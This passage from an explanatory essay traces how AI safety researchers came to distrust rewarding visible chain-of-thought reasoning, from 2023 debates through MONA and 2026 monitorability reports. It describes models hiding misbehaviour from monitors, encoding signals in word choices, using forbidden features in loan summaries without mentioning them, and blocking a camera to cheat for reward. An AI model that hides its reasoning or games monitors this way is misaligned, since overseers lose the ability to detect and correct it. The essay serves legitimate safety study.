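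One reader thought OpenAI had probably used process supervision, and asked whether it would help if a supervising model checked that each step was correct, relevant and understandable. Demski answered that many versions of this wouldn't help, because the supervisor can miss the patterns that matter. In a made-up example, a model starts a step with "Now" when it is more likely to use one method and "So" when it is more likely to use another, and later steps depend on the difference. A grader would approve both because both are readable, so grading for readability can prevent reasoning that looks unreadable without preventing hidden messages.

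Demski was more hopeful about paraphrasing the steps and penalizing the model if its answer changed. This would remove the signal in the example. But the paraphrasing system would have to vary the wording enough to destroy every such signal, and the model must not be able to manipulate that system.

Demski's argument challenges OpenAI's 2023 safety claim more directly than most of the comments that year did. OpenAI had said that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. If Demski is right, people can endorse every step without knowing what the steps are doing.

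Others defended o1 because they thought the alternatives were worse. In one reply, a commenter argued that models trained to reason out loud might be better for safety, provided that their written reasoning stays faithful to their actual reasoning under further training. They thought this was possible but wouldn't necessarily happen by default. Another ranked four designs:

| Design | Safety | Capability |
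|---|---|---|
| An ordinary language model with some RLHF, run by a program that organizes its work | Highest | Lowest |
| A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful | Second | Third |
| The same without those measures, so that the text drifts into a private jargon | Third | Second |
| A model that reasons internally without having to write anything | Lowest | Highest |

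The alignment tax is positive at every step in this ranking, the opposite of what AE Studio's team had hoped for. The commenter expected companies to move down the list while persuading themselves that each change was safe. But the commenter also thought enough research on faithful reasoning might keep the field at the second design for some time, possibly until AGI. They considered o1 worth defending only if someone did that research.

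A third commenter doubted that o1 had moved far from training with frequent feedback, and thought training on rare feedback wouldn't be competitive until after AI had automated alignment research. This commenter was imagining goals that take one to ten years, with no reward along the way. But Demski had in mind a scale from RLHF, where feedback is frequent, to chess, where it comes only at the end of the game, and thought o1 was moving toward the chess end. Step-level supervision would move a model back toward frequent feedback, so part of the safety argument for it holds even if step labels contributed nothing to o1.

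A December 2024 post, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, objected to o1 on broader grounds. Its writer considered ordinary language models fairly safe, even when many calls are linked together, because models that imitate human text have little reason to exceed human ability or plan ahead. But the writer argued that training a model on whether it solves hard problems rewards planning, and means people can no longer trust the chain of thought to show the model's real reasoning. Even if developers require the text to look logical, the model may hide useful information in it.

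Someone replied that o1's approach was an improvement because it gets more ability from the same underlying model and does more of its reasoning in readable text. Another reader called this misleading because they thought the real reasoning still happens inside the network and the text is only a projection of it.

The defender and the writer eventually found that they were comparing different things. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a base model gets 50 on a test and that reinforcement learning on its chain of thought raises this to 80. A much larger model that answers immediately also gets 80. The writer compared the first model before and after training, and saw a more capable and less predictable system. The defender compared the two models that score 80 and preferred the one that writes out its reasoning, but agreed that adding this kind of training to a given model makes it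 riskier.

The right comparison depends on whether companies would reach 80 anyway. The defender thought commercial and political pressure would get them there by one route or another, while the writer thought the first priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous level of capability at all. Someone who agrees with the defender has a reason to welcome work that makes readable reasoning competitive, and the same reason supports having published the 2023 result. To someone who agrees with the writer, that result looks like another way to get from 50 to 80.

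These arguments were about o1 and reinforcement learning, and none was a verdict on OpenAI's decision to publish its 2023 paper. The critics mainly objected to rewarding outcomes, which step-level supervision was originally meant to replace.

### Scoring a forecast from July 2023

The critics' complaint resembled a forecast that Oliver Habryka had made the year before, in reply to Christiano's defense of language-model agents. Habryka expected developers to move to more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would make agents harder to check. Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from RLHF. Both were open to betting, but they didn't set precise terms in that exchange, so deciding who was right takes some judgment.

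| Forecast | How it stood in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Christiano: end-to-end optimization would matter little | Wrong |
| Habryka: it would make a big difference to performance | Right |
| Christiano: chain of thought would improve further and further on snap answers | Right |
| Habryka: chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved | Unsettled |
| Habryka: internal reasoning would take over from written reasoning | Had not happened |

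DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives the clearest evidence on the first two. Outcome-based training raised its AIME score about fivefold. OpenAI's o1 supports the same conclusion less clearly, because OpenAI might have rewarded steps as well as outcomes.

But R1-Zero improved by writing longer solutions, not by learning to answer instantly. Christiano was therefore right that written reasoning would become more valuable, but wrong about what would produce it. In 2023 he thought models had learned to use a chain of thought almost entirely by copying people. R1-Zero learned to check its work through reinforcement learning, although its original training data presumably included plenty of human reasoning.

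Christiano's mistake matters for step-level supervision because his plan would have required developers to give up rewarding final results, which turned out to be one of the most effective methods available. He wanted them to improve a model's answers with chains of thought and small subtasks, then train the model to produce such answers directly, with an overseer judging its actions in advance. He thought this had a much better chance of competing than pure imitation.

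Readers returned to Habryka's other predictions after DeepSeek's models appeared. One thought the forecast about internal reasoning had been largely falsified, since the language models of the time couldn't reliably combine even two facts without writing out the intermediate step. The respondent said models already answered most questions correctly when forced to start answering immediately, and needed visible reasoning only for the hardest ones. The respondent added that odd things were already happening in DeepSeek's chains of thought, and offered to bet that there would be many more.

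## 2025 and 2026: why researchers became wary of rewarding visible reasoning

In 2023 OpenAI argued that process supervision was good for safety because it trains a model to write a chain of thought people approve of. By 2025 many safety researchers, including some who had worked on the 2023 research, wanted developers to avoid training the chain of thought for approval. They had come to value readable reasoning mainly as a way to catch a model misbehaving, and training it for approval could spoil it for that purpose.

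### Why OpenAI left o1's reasoning alone

OpenAI had not trained o1's chain of thought to follow company policy or users' preferences, because it wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning. The company hoped to "read the mind" of the model, which works only if the text is legible and matches the model's actual thinking. The model therefore needed "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". Because unaltered reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to read, OpenAI showed users a model-written summary and taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

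In its o1 announcement, OpenAI ruled out training the model's chain of thought for policy and preferences, but it also said that it had integrated its safety policies into the chain of thought. *Deliberative Alignment*, its December 2024 paper, explained how both could be true. OpenAI taught its o-series models the safety policies and how to reason about them, but it did not show the chain of thought to the reward model it used in reinforcement learning. The announcement didn't mention mathematical correctness, so OpenAI may still have graded reasoning steps for that.

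OpenAI was working on models that develop their own reasoning well before o1. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave the company confidence in scaling up reasoning models. He described the method as letting pretrained models "form their own chains of thought". OpenAI published its step labels at about the same time as those results, so if the labels contributed to them, they probably did so through internal use, not publication.

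### Why approval and monitoring pull apart

Overseers read a model's chain of thought as evidence of what the model is doing. That evidence is less reliable if training rewards the model for what it writes there, because the model can learn to write what earns reward instead of what reflects its behavior.

The main experiment on this is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), whose first author, Bowen Baker, had co-written the 2023 paper. It found that penalizing a model for bad reasoning can teach the model to conceal it. Here is an invented example of why that matters, for 1,000 attempts at a programming task:

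| | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 100 | 60 |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 90 | 3 |
| Cheating that the monitor misses | 10 | 57 |

With the penalty, the model cheats less often, but far more cheating passes as clean. Nearly 6% of the attempts that look clean are cheating (57 of 997), compared with about 1% without the penalty (10 of 910).

In OpenAI's experiment, the penalty also led the model to complete more tasks honestly. Judged by task results alone, this looks like the negative alignment tax that OpenAI had hoped for in 2023. AE Studio had expected competition to spread methods with a negative tax, and it would spread this one too, weakening monitoring. OpenAI found that light pressure on the reasoning could make models both more capable and better aligned. But it thought developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to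 hide its intentions, so it advised great caution with light pressure and recommended against strong pressure.

These results don't transfer directly to step labels in mathematics. If a model writes that x² means 2 times x, the mistake is visible in the text. With a competent grader, the model can improve its grade only by writing a valid step, which is what the grader wanted. But if the model writes that it will guess the answer and fill in the working later, it is describing something the grader can't observe. If that sentence disappears after training, the grader can't tell whether the model has stopped guessing.

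In practice, the two kinds of grading overlap. A reward for correct steps may discourage a reasoning model from writing down its failed attempts, so the overseer would read a tidy proof instead of a record of the search. A model that guesses 12 and then writes a sound derivation of 12 would also get full marks for every step, though the derivation doesn't show how the model got the answer. Gwern's three-way trade-off predicted this kind of result, in which the text is readable and the answer is right, but the account of how the model reached it is inaccurate.

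OpenAI's 2023 experiment avoided the problem because it used step labels only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A developer could use a process reward model (PRM) the same way and still follow the 2025 advice, but reinforcement learning on step grades would conflict with it.

### What the 2025 position paper said about process supervision

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations published a joint position, which they revised that December. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the readability of reasoning models a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It is partly a reassessment of process supervision by people who had worked on it:

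| Person | Connection to the earlier work | Role in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen Baker | Co-author of OpenAI's 2023 paper | Senior author |
| Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman | Co-authors of OpenAI's 2023 paper | Endorsers |
| Geoffrey Irving | Co-author of DeepMind's 2022 comparison | Author |
| Mark Chen, Wojciech Zaremba, Dan Hendrycks | Thanked in OpenAI's 2023 paper | Authors |

None of them retracted the earlier result by signing, and someone can endorse a paper without agreeing with every sentence in it.

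Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehavior. The first is that models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't need to. The second is that they have to write down some of their reasoning when it is long enough. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed number of layers, and information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do 10 dependent steps of reasoning in one pass and a plan takes 50. The model must then write down intermediate results at least four times. If the most dangerous plans are long, some of the planning has to appear in the text. The researchers cautioned that a monitor may not understand that text, and that the incriminating part of the reasoning may not be in it.

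One of Ought and OpenAI's main arguments for process supervision was that outcome supervision rewards answers regardless of how the model reached them. Korbak and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a model rewarded only for its answers has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. Citing the 2022 and 2023 papers, they said process supervision directly shapes the reasoning, for example to make it shorter, more valid, different in style or free of offensive content. They warned that such training might make the chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

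That list puts checking for validity next to checking for offensive content. The evidence they cited was Baker's experiment, which penalized signs of misbehavior, so it supports the warning more strongly for that kind of grading than for grading algebra.

Researchers didn't think outcome-based reinforcement learning was safe for monitoring either. With enough of it, reasoning might drift away from readable English, and R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early sign of this. Training can also influence the reasoning indirectly, even if a company never grades it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may change both. And if developers use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that allow cheating, then over many training runs they may select for models whose cheating the monitor misses.

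The authors also thought process supervision could make models reason in safer ways and help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate, which was Ought's original hope. If it "dramatically improved alignment" and monitorability fell only slightly, they thought a developer might reasonably accept the loss. They worried that a firm promise never to touch the chain of thought could rule out better safety methods. Lightman and colleagues had called process supervision "inherently safer" two years earlier, but some of the same people now thought its safety depended on a trade-off that nobody had measured well.

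### MONA and rewards based on foresight

Google DeepMind's MONA, from January 2025, is the best-developed case for continuing with a form of process supervision. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method follows Christiano's rule that an action's reward can't depend on its consequences, so Farquhar and colleagues replaced the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count with a judgment:

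reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its future usefulness

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. In most applications, a step would be roughly one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. A developer could therefore grade each step and leave the private reasoning before it ungraded, which would fit OpenAI's policy for o1. But if the overseer read that reasoning before giving a grade, the grades would again put pressure on the reasoning.

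The team tested MONA in three settings, including the programming task where a model could write easy tests for itself and the loan task where it had to leave the applicant's nationality out of its summary. In the artificial loan data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

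Farquhar and colleagues concluded that anyone who trains a model against a monitor should avoid ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. But in one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspected that the model already tended not to mention it before training. So the incentive to use nationality came from the later reward for correct decisions, and removing the penalty would not have made the model open about it.

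The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 per move, and the game ended once the camera saw a box go in. By blocking the camera first, the agent could push in both boxes. If the honest route takes 10 moves and the cheating route takes 30 (numbers made up for illustration), they are worth

1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and 2 − 0.30 = 1.70.

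An agent that optimizes far enough ahead will block the camera, but a MONA agent won't, because blocking it brings no immediate reward and the overseer doesn't approve of it. When the team made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to optimize further ahead to finish the job at all, and the further ahead it optimized, the more likely it was to cheat. Even with very noisy estimates, the team could find an intermediate setting at which the agent did the job well without cheating.

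The loss in performance is hard to judge from these experiments. MONA reduces training reward almost by definition, but in all three settings the lost reward came from cheating. In real work, some of it would come from good strategies that overseers don't recognize in advance, like AlphaGo's move 37.

How much a developer loses depends on where the overseer's estimates come from. In the safest version, overseers approve only actions they could use to finish the task themselves, which rules out many actions. In the version the team expected to suit most cases, overseers predict how useful an action will be to the agent. If they also ran the rest of the task in a simulator and scored the result, the model would earn more reward, but more of the incentive to cheat would return. Approval based on the real outcome is ordinary reinforcement learning.

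The DeepMind team recommended better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 before resorting to MONA, but they expected monitoring to become insufficient as models grew more capable.

### Companies graded reasoning by accident

Even companies that intended to leave the chain of thought ungraded found it difficult. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability, so preserving it hadn't been a top priority for the company. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

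OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some of its released models. It investigated and thought the grading was unlikely to have substantially harmed monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. So a limited amount of grading may do little damage. The incident also means that outsiders can't assume a model's reasoning is free of such training just because its developer has a policy against it.

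### Monitorability by December 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning caught more than watching its actions alone, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, which suggested that they might also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

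Attitudes changed with GPT-6 Astra. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. People who had written the 2025 position paper together now disagreed. Pachocki, who was one of them, warned against a race into unmonitorability while leading research at the company that had built the model.

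Two months later, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026): how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control its written reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes to network design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The team called these measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

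draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence about pretraining. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and reducing it is a basic aim of pretraining. The post argued that each improvement lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. It added that, according to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. A network like that can do more steps in each pass, which weakens the argument that long plans have to appear in the text.

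In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI monitorable were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still had trouble doing this over very long texts. The tests don't show how often models do this without being asked.

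These trends weaken the objection that grading a model's reasoning makes it harder to monitor, since better pretraining may erode monitorability anyway. But they don't restore the 2023 safety case for process supervision. When a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, the steps it does write may have little to do with how it found the answer, which is a problem for graders as well as monitors. Step grades remain useful for mathematics because the proof can still be checked, but they are less informative about what the model is trying to do.

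### Training reasoning to be informative

Some researchers think training could make a chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposed an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage doesn't grade the reasoning as good or bad, or train the model against a monitor.

They measured informativeness by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications. Before seeing its reasoning, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about its decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits of information.

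The researchers tried this on three models that they had made harder to monitor in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. On models they had not altered this way, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses. So at least one kind of reward for visible reasoning seems to help oversight, which counts against a rule that developers should never train the chain of thought.

The full paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), also requires that the training not make a model better at manipulating its reasoning, and acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee this. Informative reasoning can also leave out what an overseer most wants to know. For example, a chain of thought that ends with a plan to reject a loan predicts the decision perfectly, even if it never mentions that the reason was the applicant's nationality.
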